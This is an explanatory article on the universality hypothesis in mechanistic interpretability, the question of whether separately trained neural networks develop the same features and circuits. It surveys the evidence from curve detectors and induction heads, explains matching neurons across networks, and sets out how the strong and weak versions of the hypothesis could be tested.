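# The universality hypothesis in mechanistic interpretability

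## What does the universality hypothesis claim?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that artificial neural networks trained separately end up with much the same internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, states the hypothesis this way: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

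### Networks, weights and seeds

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixels and the last gives a score for each category, such as "car" or "tabby cat". Training starts from random weights. An optimisation procedure works through examples, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error.

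The weights need to start at random values so that the neurons in a layer can develop differently. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that neurons in the same hidden layer (a layer between input and output) are interchangeable. If they all started with the same weights, they would all receive the same corrections, and the whole layer would behave like a single neuron. The random values also influence which neuron does which job, so a second run from other random values produces a different network.

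Researchers set a training run's random choices with a number called a seed, so changing only the seed gives a different network from the same recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten such runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same code, settings and text collection, but the different seeds changed the starting weights and how the text was grouped into batches. On multiple-choice questions, networks of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

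In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starts, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Networks with such similar accuracy might have learned the same things, or radically different things that work equally well. The universality hypothesis is that they learned the same things.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, each image produces a pair of activations, which is a point on a plane. If the first neuron responds only to wheels, then "wheel" is a feature and its direction is the first axis, (1, 0).

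A feature can also lie between the axes. Suppose another two-neuron layer represents "car" by the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength of "car" in an image is then 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. An image with activations (3, 4) scores 5, while an image with activations (5, 0) scores 3, even though its first neuron is more active. The layer represents cars even though neither neuron is a car detector. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

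A circuit is a subgraph of a network that carries out a computation. It consists of features or components and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues give the example of a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. This neuron takes input from window and wheel detectors in earlier layers. Its weights are larger for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part, so it responds when windows sit above wheels. A circuit's algorithm is the procedure it carries out, described without reference to particular neurons or weights. In this case, the algorithm is to detect windows above wheels. Circuits in language models are often made of larger components, such as attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's.

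### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If every neuron represented one feature instead, comparing two networks would be fairly easy. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity makes circuits, as well as neurons, harder to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

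The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In InceptionV1, the layer after the clean car neuron has no clean car neuron of its own. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

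Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm when two features rarely occur together. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have far more room.

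A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next word. The prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

To pull features apart, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool trained on a network's activations to rewrite them as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In symbols, for an activation vector x,

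x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f says how strongly that entry is active on the input. Training pushes down two quantities at once: the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The second penalty drives most of the f's to zero on any one input. The hope is that Korean text, say, gets an entry to itself instead of a share in a neuron that also responds to citations. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They chose that number. On the same layer they also trained dictionaries with as few as 512 entries and as many as 131,072.

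### "Analogous", "features", "across"

With these terms defined, the hypothesis is easy to restate but still hard to make precise, mostly because of three of its words.

"Analogous" is weaker than "identical", and nobody has settled how much weaker. Olah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies. Their activations would correlate over most collections of photographs, because dogs have fur, but the two are importantly different features. A high correlation between neurons in two networks therefore doesn't establish that they detect the same thing. Circuits can also be alike in some respects and not in others. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of language models on computer code, distinguishes which concepts a network has circuitry for, at what depth it processes them, and how the circuitry builds up over the layers. Two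 networks could match only in the concepts, and whether they then have "analogous circuits" depends on what the person asking wants to know.

The term "features" is a bigger problem, because the field has no agreed definition of it. Elhage and colleagues consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be any property that humans find understandable, but a network might detect something real that humans don't yet understand. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Their example is curve detectors, which qualify because they turn up reliably across capable vision models. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, which is a serious problem for universality, because if features must turn up reliably to count as features, the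 claim that they are universal is partly true by definition.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), avoids this circularity by defining a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the concept's expression. Under this definition, researchers can find a feature in one network and then look for it in another, as a test of universality requires. The survey also warns that the structure a researcher finds may be only one of several that the network uses to represent the same concept.

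The word "across" covers a range of claims, because two networks may differ only in their seed, or also in architecture, training data, task or even the kind of data. The original wording, "models and tasks", is ambitious. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives a more cautious version, in which "similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits". If two networks that differed only in seed formed different circuits, that would be evidence against both versions, since this is the easiest case. Finding similar circuits in them would be very weak evidence that an image classifier and a language model have anything in common. When networks differ in several ways at once, comparing them cannot show what caused a difference in the results. *What, Where, and How* acknowledges that a difference between its two models could come from the data, the architecture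 or the starting weights.

### Why neurons need matching

Suppose a researcher finds a curve detector at position 17 in a layer of one network, and at position 17 in another network finds something that responds to the colour green. This tells her nothing. The order of the neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, and the reason is elementary. What the next layer receives from a hidden layer is a sum with one term per neuron,

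a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where w and b are a neuron's incoming weights and constant, σ is the fixed function, and a holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, swaps two terms of a sum, and the total stays the same for every possible input. The rearranged network computes exactly the same function as before.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such rearrangements at 10^3498 for a modest network with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^82 atoms. Only the seed determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches.

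Any comparison of neurons therefore needs a matching step first. Li and colleagues ran two networks over the same images, computed the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one and every neuron in the same layer of the other, and looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They also tried a looser rule that lets several neurons share a partner. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner, while the looser rule allows it to share a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues describe an alternative that pairs neurons by their weights and needs no images. It is harder to compute because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so the layers can't be matched independently. Either method returns the best available pairing, even if that pairing is poor.

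The scale of a neuron's activation is as arbitrary as the neuron's position. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. This is one reason to compare neurons by correlation, which ignores scale. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every layer adds its output to a running total that has no natural axes. McCann (2026) found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that models trained from different seeds can differ there by a rotation of the whole space. Sparse autoencoder features also need to be matched, because the entries of a dictionary come in an arbitrary order.

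### What turns on the answer

The hypothesis matters in practice because it bears on whether knowledge of one network applies to the next. If it holds in a strong form, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and consult it when a new model appears. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that universality matters to theorists because behaviour shared by many systems should depend on what they have in common, and so should have a simpler description than any one of the systems. If the hypothesis is mostly false, Olah and colleagues expect that researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Interpretability would still be possible, but much of what researchers learned about a model would stop being useful once that model was replaced.

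## Where did the hypothesis come from?

### Stripes in the first layer

The hypothesis grew out of a pattern familiar to anyone who trains image classifiers on photographs. The weights of a first-layer neuron form a small picture, and in network after network many of these pictures are Gabor filters: parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edge of the patch. For vertical stripes, the weight at a point (x, y) is roughly

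w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

The cosine makes stripes that repeat every λ pixels, φ shifts them sideways, and the exponential fades them out over a distance of about s. A neuron with these weights responds strongly to a vertical edge in the right place and weakly to a blank wall. Rotating the formula gives detectors for edges at other angles. Most of the remaining first-layer neurons detect colour.

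Olah and colleagues start their case for universality with what they call "a widely accepted fact", that Gabor filters recur in the first layers of vision models. They ask whether, if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be surprising for those features to recur and connect in the same ways. The question is reasonable, but the argument is weak because a first layer can only combine pixels within a small patch, and there may not be many useful ways to do that. Later layers have far more options, so researchers had to check whether their features recur too.

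### Convergent learning, 2015

Li and colleagues studied universality under the name "convergent learning". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of research on universality to Li and colleagues' paper.

The four classifiers that they compared were lightly modified copies of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it amounts to one detector scanned across the picture. They trained the copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recorded each neuron's activations on a separate set of ImageNet pictures. After pairing neurons by correlation, they found near-perfect matches at the top of the first layer's list and correlations of only about 0.3 at the bottom. Deeper layers mostly did worse.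 These are the figures for two of the networks:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the fourth layer, only about 30 of the 384 neurons had even a moderately good partner. The choice of correlation as the measure doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers switched to mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

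A neuron can lack a partner even when two networks represent exactly the same things, so these numbers are weaker evidence against universality beyond the second layer than they appear. Suppose one network has four neurons that each store one of four unrelated, equally variable features, while another network stores the same features as four different equal mixtures. If we ignore the ReLU, every neuron in the first network correlates at 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in the second, because 1/√4 = 0.5. No neuron has a match above 0.5, but adding and subtracting the mixtures recovers each feature perfectly.

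To allow for this, Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. A fairly accurate prediction needed 4.7 neurons on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks carry much the same information, but that individual neurons divide it up differently.

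This works only for the first two layers. On the fourth and fifth, the prediction error with no penalty (0.478 and 0.484) was about as large as with the heaviest penalty (0.488 and 0.477), so the method had found little it could use for prediction. The researchers write that they don't fully understand why. Overall, they found that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. They varied only the seed and left other architectures and training data to future work.

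### Three claims about neural networks

The present form of the hypothesis, which covers circuits as well as features, dates from March 2020. That month, Olah and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, published their essay to open the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. Most of the series was about a single network, InceptionV1, which the researchers studied neuron by neuron.

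The essay makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The essay adds that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. The third claim, universality, is that different networks share features and circuits. It depends on the first two, since networks can't share features or circuits that don't exist.

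Olah and colleagues modeled this list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. The third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues conclude from this that stating a strong version of an idea is valuable even if it may prove false. Their 2020 essay therefore presents its claims, including universality, as "deliberately speculative" rather than as findings, and they intend them partly as advice about how to study networks.

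### Curves and blurred backgrounds

Most of the evidence came from two families of neurons. A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Ten of these neurons are in the same layer, each tuned to a different orientation. Their weights show that each one takes input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights are laid out along the shape of the curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for a matching bit of curve at every point of the arc. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation get negative weights.

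Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used several tests in *Curve Detectors* to establish that these neurons detect curves. Many of the photographs that most excite one of them contain clocks, so a researcher who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector. The team therefore drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neurons' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. They also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to excite the neuron as much as possible, which produced pictures of curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels closely matched how strongly the neuron had responded.

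High-low frequency detectors respond where one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred, as when a hummingbird's head feathers stand out against an out-of-focus background. InceptionV1 has fifteen of them in one layer, at different orientations, and the next layer uses them mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Researchers would naturally look for curve detectors in an artificial network, because biologists had already found them in animals' visual cortex, but nobody had thought to look for high-low frequency detectors. Their recurrence in other networks is therefore more interesting, although the group knew what to look for once it had found them in InceptionV1.

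### What counted as evidence

Olah and colleagues show examples of both detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also report seeing a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by scene instead of by object. They call this evidence "anecdotal", which is fair, because the detailed tests were on InceptionV1 and for the other networks they mostly show pictures of neurons. Every network listed is a convolutional image classifier trained on photographs, and the features come from early layers. They suspected the hypothesis was true, but left open whether these features were "the exception or the rule".

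They were just as cautious about earlier work. They pointed out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector can correlate without being the same feature, which is an objection to the kind of evidence that Li and colleagues had gathered. A high correlation should not persuade anyone who doubts that neurons detect meaningful things.

The 2020 essay set a higher standard of evidence. Researchers should characterise several features in detail, then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, they should match features between models in several layers, not just one, and then check that the weights linking those features follow the same pattern every time. The essay itself had completed only the first step, the detailed characterisation, for a few features in one network.

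### The periodic table and the unrelated animals

The essay also introduced two analogies that later writers often repeat. One is a periodic table of visual features. Just as a chemist doesn't have to rediscover carbon in every new sample, a researcher studying a new vision model would expect to find curve detectors and could look up how they work.

Olah and colleagues also ask the reader to imagine biology without universality, where the cells of every species had completely different organelles and proteins, or every species of animal had an unrelated anatomy. They ask whether anyone would then seriously study the anatomy of anything except humans and a few domestic animals. They allow for intermediate cases too, where some lessons carry over from one model to the next and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

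According to *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, the research programme depends on the paper's first two claims being true, but not on universality. The paper also suggests that finding a new feature in artificial networks first and then in brains would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

### What the later articles added

The best evidence in the thread came in January 2021, when Schubert, Voss and colleagues published *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. They found high-low frequency neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In each network, these neurons together covered the full circle of orientations.

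Schubert and colleagues then examined the weights. In InceptionV1, the neurons that feed these detectors fall into two groups, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, whatever the angle. A detector adds the fine-texture group on one side of its field and subtracts it on the other, and does the reverse with the coarse-texture group. To look for the same arrangement in other networks, they used matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table of weights into a few underlying patterns. In AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, they found a fine-texture pattern and a coarse-texture pattern in near mirror-image positions. The connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow bottleneck, which might have made the two patterns look cleaner than they were, but the same patterns also appeared in networks without one.

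This comparison covers circuits as well as features, so it is much stronger than anecdotal evidence, but it has limits. The researchers asked for the two strongest patterns, so the evidence is in what those patterns were, not in how many there were. The comparison also covers only one step between layers, whereas the 2020 standard was several. The researchers' only evidence from different training data was some "candidate" detectors in a copy of AlexNet trained on Places.

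The group planned three publications on curve-detecting neurons, covering their behaviour, their circuits and how they compare between models. The first two appeared, but the third is not among the thread's articles. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out the curve-detection algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, then built their own version by setting the weights by hand. Their artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. This is a strong check on their understanding of one network, and it means other researchers know exactly what circuit to look for in a second.

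The thread covers curves in other models only briefly. *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model the group explored in detail had curve detectors. Many shared a quirk that the researchers call combing, a slight extra response to short lines sticking out at right angles from the curve. Combing also appeared in models trained on Places365. It is arguably better evidence for universality than the response to curves, because many different mechanisms could respond to curves but fewer would have the same side effect. Still, the photographs could be the cause, since wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim. The researchers had no favoured explanation.

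After these articles appeared, Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, reviewed the thread in his *Alignment Newsletter* (2021). He still called universality the most speculative of the three claims and said it had no direct support. That slightly understates the high-low frequency work but describes the rest fairly. He was much more impressed by the evidence on features and circuits. By his account, the hand-built curve detector involved about 50,000 weights, although it handled colours and textures less well than the original.

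In April 2021, Voss and colleagues extended the question to larger structures in *Branch Specialization*. Some networks split a layer into branches, groups of neurons that can't exchange information until the branches rejoin. The designers of AlexNet had split its first two layers this way so that they could train it on two graphics chips, and they noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters collected on one branch and colour detectors on the other. (Li and colleagues had removed this split from their copies because they wanted to see only the structure that arises without it.) Voss and colleagues found the same division whenever they retrained AlexNet. They also found it in other architectures whose first few layers they had split in two, and when they trained on Places instead of ImageNet.

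Their explanation is that the branches expose a division that already exists in ordinary networks. To test it, they took a version of InceptionV1 with no split between its first two layers and analysed how the neurons in those layers connect. The largest pattern separated colour from black-and-white, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places365. The second largest appeared to separate high frequencies from low, meaning fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a layer with more branches would also divide by frequency, and it did in a small four-branch network they built. This was only one network, but few claims in the thread were tested this way.

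The article also reports that in one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related neurons sit in a branch that holds 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of that happening by chance is below 1 in 10²⁰. This shows that curve neurons cluster together in InceptionV1, but Voss and colleagues again have only anecdotal evidence that they do so in other networks.

### From images to language

Nearly all of this concerned image classifiers. By 2022 Olah was at Anthropic, where Olsson and colleagues applied the idea to language models in their paper on induction heads. They define universality as multiple models developing "the same features and circuits", which replaces "analogous" in the 2020 wording with "same".

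They point out that language model researchers had already been assuming a kind of universality without naming it. For example, researchers widely accepted that many transformers contain "previous token" heads, which are attention heads that look back from each word (or piece of a word) to the one just before it. Two such heads in different models are convenient to compare because they have the same attention pattern, meaning that they draw on the same positions in a text. Researchers can give both models the same text and read each pattern directly as a table of positions, whereas they have to match curve detectors by what the detectors respond to.

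Attention patterns are convenient, but they show only where a head gets its information, not what information it passes on. Two heads could both attend to the previous word and copy different things from it. So Olsson and colleagues say only that shared attention patterns are "kind of analogous" to shared features in vision. For induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, they also examined the weights that determine where a head attends and what it copies, so that their claim would apply to circuits too.

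The hypothesis has since become more central than it was to those who first proposed it. In late 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations* credited it jointly to the 2015 and 2020 papers, which is generous to the 2015 paper because Li and colleagues compared neurons, not circuits. It also described the task of interpreting large models as "dire" if universality is false, with little hope of finding common patterns across starting weights, architectures and datasets. Olah and colleagues had thought in 2020 that circuits research could continue even if universality were false.

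## What are the weak and strong versions, and what would confirm or refute each?

Whether universality is true depends on how much two networks would have to share, so the hypothesis is usually split into a strong and a weak version. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) made this split in *A Toy Model of Universality* after training small networks on an algebraic task and finding that they all used one general method but differed in the details. They define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common principles to discover, but that each model implements them "in a somewhat arbitrary way".

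If weak universality is true but strong universality is not, a researcher who understands one network can expect to recognise the general method in the next, but she still has to find that network's particular features and circuits.

### One pair of names, several claims

Later writers kept these names but changed the claims. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define the strong version as the claim that the same "core" features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. The word "core" makes the claim much easier to defend. A feature that is missing from one network refutes Chughtai and colleagues' version, but a defender of the "core" version can reply that the feature wasn't core, unless somebody listed the core features beforehand. Bereska and Gavves's weak version, which is close to the 2023 one, is that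 models "generally" converge on analogous solutions, while the specific features and circuits vary with the seed, architecture and training settings.

Barez and colleagues define the two versions differently. For them, weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they represent information differently. Strong universality means that the representations themselves converge on a single standard form that every network approximates. They therefore count recurring features and circuits as evidence for weak universality, whereas under the 2023 definitions strong universality predicts them. As a result, two writers could agree about every experimental result and still disagree about which version the results support.

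The definitions also differ in which networks they cover. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses "strong universality" for the claim that different systems converge on the same representation of the world regardless of their data and architecture. If two networks trained on very different photographs learned different features, that would count against this claim, but not against universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it, which covers only networks trained in similar ways.

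*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines universality as the extent to which similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, without separating weak and strong versions. This definition suits the evidence, which comes in degrees, but it gives researchers a quantity to measure rather than a claim that could be true or false.

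From here on, "strong universality" means, as it does for Chughtai and colleagues, that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. "Weak universality" means that networks share common principles or one family of solutions, but their features and circuits vary. The main advantage of these definitions is that they make the strong version easy to refute.

### Features, circuits and algorithms can come apart

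Two networks can share features, circuits or algorithms, and they can share some of these without the others. For example, two networks can have the same features and connect them differently. Suppose both must output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Call the switches a and b, where each is 1 when on and 0 when off. Both networks represent the same four features: a, b, "both on" and "at least one on". They compute the output like this:

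Network 1: output = (at least one on) − (both on)

Network 2: output = a + b − 2 × (both on)

Both formulas are right in all four cases. Network 2 also has the "at least one on" feature, but uses it for something else. A researcher who only lists features would find no difference between the networks. But if she sets "at least one on" to zero, network 1 gives the wrong answer unless both switches are off, while network 2 is still right in all four cases.

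Two networks can also run the same algorithm on different features. Suppose the task is to add hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Both networks turn each hour into an angle, add the angles and find the hour that matches the total. Network 1 uses 30 degrees per hour, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The total of 420 is the same direction as 60, its angle for 2. Network 2 uses 150 degrees per hour. After removing full turns, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 30, and the total of 300 is its angle for 2.

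The two networks use the same algorithm, but their features are different properties of the hour. In network 1, 3 o'clock is next to 4 o'clock, while in network 2 it is next to 8 o'clock. If the networks store each angle as a cosine and a sine, then over the twelve hours each of network 1's values has a correlation of exactly zero with each of network 2's. Anyone who compared only the activations would conclude that the networks had nothing in common. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied differ in much the same way.

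Two networks that share a circuit also share the features in it and run the same algorithm, but sharing features or an algorithm doesn't guarantee sharing a circuit. A network that lacks a feature therefore also lacks every circuit that needs it. Showing that two networks run the same algorithm, however, is no evidence that they have the same features. These inferences are less reliable for circuits made of attention heads, because matching attention patterns don't guarantee matching features.

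The two networks in the switch example have the same representations but compute the answer by different steps. This is also a problem for Barez and colleagues' usage, because their strong version sounds as if it should include their weak one.

### Which networks, and how many features?

A claim of universality must also specify which networks it covers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* collects reports of similar representations in networks that differ in starting weights, width, architecture, training images or training objective, and even between vision models and language models. Similarity between networks that differ only in starting weights supports just the narrowest claim.

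Anyone stating the hypothesis should also specify whether it covers all features, most or some. "Some features recur" is hardly in doubt, given how often Gabor filters appear in first layers, and "all features recur" is false if a single feature is missing from a single network. Claims between these two are more interesting, but they need to specify what share of features recur and across how many networks. Suppose that each feature on some list has a 90% chance of appearing in any one training run, independently of the others. Two networks will then share 81% of the list on average, but only about 35% of it will appear in all ten networks trained from ten seeds, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A researcher comparing two networks could therefore correctly report that most features are universal, while another comparing ten could correctly report that most are not.

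Even when two studies cover the same networks, the answer can depend on what they compare. *What, Where, and How*, published by Piotr Wilam in July 2026, illustrates this. It compared two language models for computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that contained it and another that used its keyword in some other role, for example inside a comment. Wilam counted neurons as part of the construct's circuitry if they responded to every prompt in the first set but not to the keyword in its other roles.

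The two models were fairly similar in which constructs had circuitry of their own. Wilam ranked the constructs in each model by the share of responding neurons that were specific to the construct. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would be an identical order, and 0 no relationship).

The models differed in where the construct-specific share peaked. In Qwen it peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network, while in DeepSeek it peaked at layers 6 and 7 of 32, about a fifth of the way through. Within each model, the location was consistent across the two programming languages.

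Qwen and DeepSeek also differed in how their circuits built up from layer to layer. For six Python keywords, Qwen's circuits had a sharp spike at layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly.

Wilam concludes that universality holds for content and fails for organisation. This is a useful distinction, but two models can't support that general a conclusion, and the evidence for agreement about content is fairly weak. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in rank unexplained. The correlation also compares only *how much* specific circuitry each construct gets, so two models could agree completely and still process the construct in unrelated ways. Wilam tested the effect of disabling the neurons in this circuitry in only one of the four combinations of model and language, where four constructs passed clearly, two passed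 narrowly and one failed.

The disagreement about layers doesn't refute strong universality either, because the definition doesn't require a shared circuit to be at the same depth in each model. But it matters in practice, because a monitoring tool that reads layer 19 in Qwen would read the wrong layer if used on DeepSeek.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers often cite equal accuracy, correlated activations or similar-looking examples as signs that two networks work alike. None of these is enough.

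In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) clearly demonstrate the problem with accuracy. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers to carry out each procedure, with different architectures and weights. Four of the procedures start by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, which works because a sorted list with a duplicate or a gap can't alternate throughout. The other two procedures look for duplicates without sorting. One of them replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, so their accuracy can't be used to tell which ones sort.

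Correlated activations are a little more informative, but they can't distinguish a fur detector from a dog-body detector. Some agreement also doesn't require training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks share dimensions with one another far above chance. Similar-looking examples are ambiguous because two neurons that activate most strongly on photographs containing clocks might be two curve detectors, two clock detectors or one of each.

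The table sets out what would be better evidence at each level.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would confirm it | What would refute it | What decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, strong | The same features appear in every similarly trained network | Researchers name features in advance and find them in new networks, using tests that rule out lookalikes | A network lacks one of the features, and the search method finds that feature where it does exist | Correlated activations; similar-looking examples |
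| Features, weak | Every network draws its features from one stated family | New networks rely only on features from the family | A network relies on a feature outside the family | Some overlap between two networks |
| Circuits, strong | The same features connect in the same way | The weights match over several layers, and cutting matching parts has matching effects | Networks with the same features connect them differently | Matching features; matching attention patterns alone |
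| Circuits, weak | The connections vary within a stated family | Each new network's circuit fits the family, and the ability disappears without it | A network does the task with a circuit outside the family | A diagram loose enough to fit any circuit |
| Algorithms, strong | Every network follows the same stated steps | Changing an intermediate step changes each network's output as the algorithm predicts | A network solves the task by other steps | Equal accuracy |
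| Algorithms, weak | Every network follows one of a few stated procedures | One of the procedures passes the same test in each new network, and its rivals fail | None of the procedures passes in some network | A description that fits any correct solution |

All networks might run exactly the same algorithm, as the two clock networks do, while their features and circuits differ. The strong claim in the rows on algorithms would then be true, but strong universality would be false because it is about features and circuits.

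Repeated success can make a claim about all networks more credible but can't fully confirm it, since there is always another network to test. A single counterexample would refute it, but counterexamples are hard to establish because a feature that seems missing may be spread over many neurons. This may be why Li and colleagues couldn't match many of the features they studied. A researcher who reports that a feature is missing should therefore show that the method detects it in networks that have it.

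Some results cited against strong universality don't contradict it. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks learned different features, and different numbers of features, from one seed to the next. Both findings do contradict strong universality as defined. But the researchers also expected networks to prefer simpler features and to learn features in a consistent order, and counted exceptions as further evidence against the strong version. The definition implies neither, since ten networks could all learn the same complicated features in ten different orders.

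### Can weak universality be wrong?

Weak universality is much easier to defend than strong universality, perhaps too easy. Any two networks that solve a task share an algorithm if it is described as abstractly as "take the input and return the right answer". No possible network could contradict weak universality at that level of abstraction, so the claim would be uninformative.

Sun and Toneva make this objection precise. They describe a network's computation as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from the input and earlier variables. The coarsest description has one variable, the output, and one rule, the whole network. Every network that solves the task fits this description. The most detailed description has a variable for every neuron, and almost nothing fits it except a copy of the original network. Useful descriptions are somewhere in between. Sun and Toneva show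 that any sensible notion of "the same algorithm" depends on fixing the level of description first, and nothing inside a network determines which level is right.

The number of different algorithms that the list-checking networks run depends on the level of detail in the description. Described in full detail, they run six. Grouped only by whether they sort the list, they run two. If the description is "check that every number appears once", they all run the same one. A researcher who wanted to find or deny universality could therefore pick the level that gave that result.

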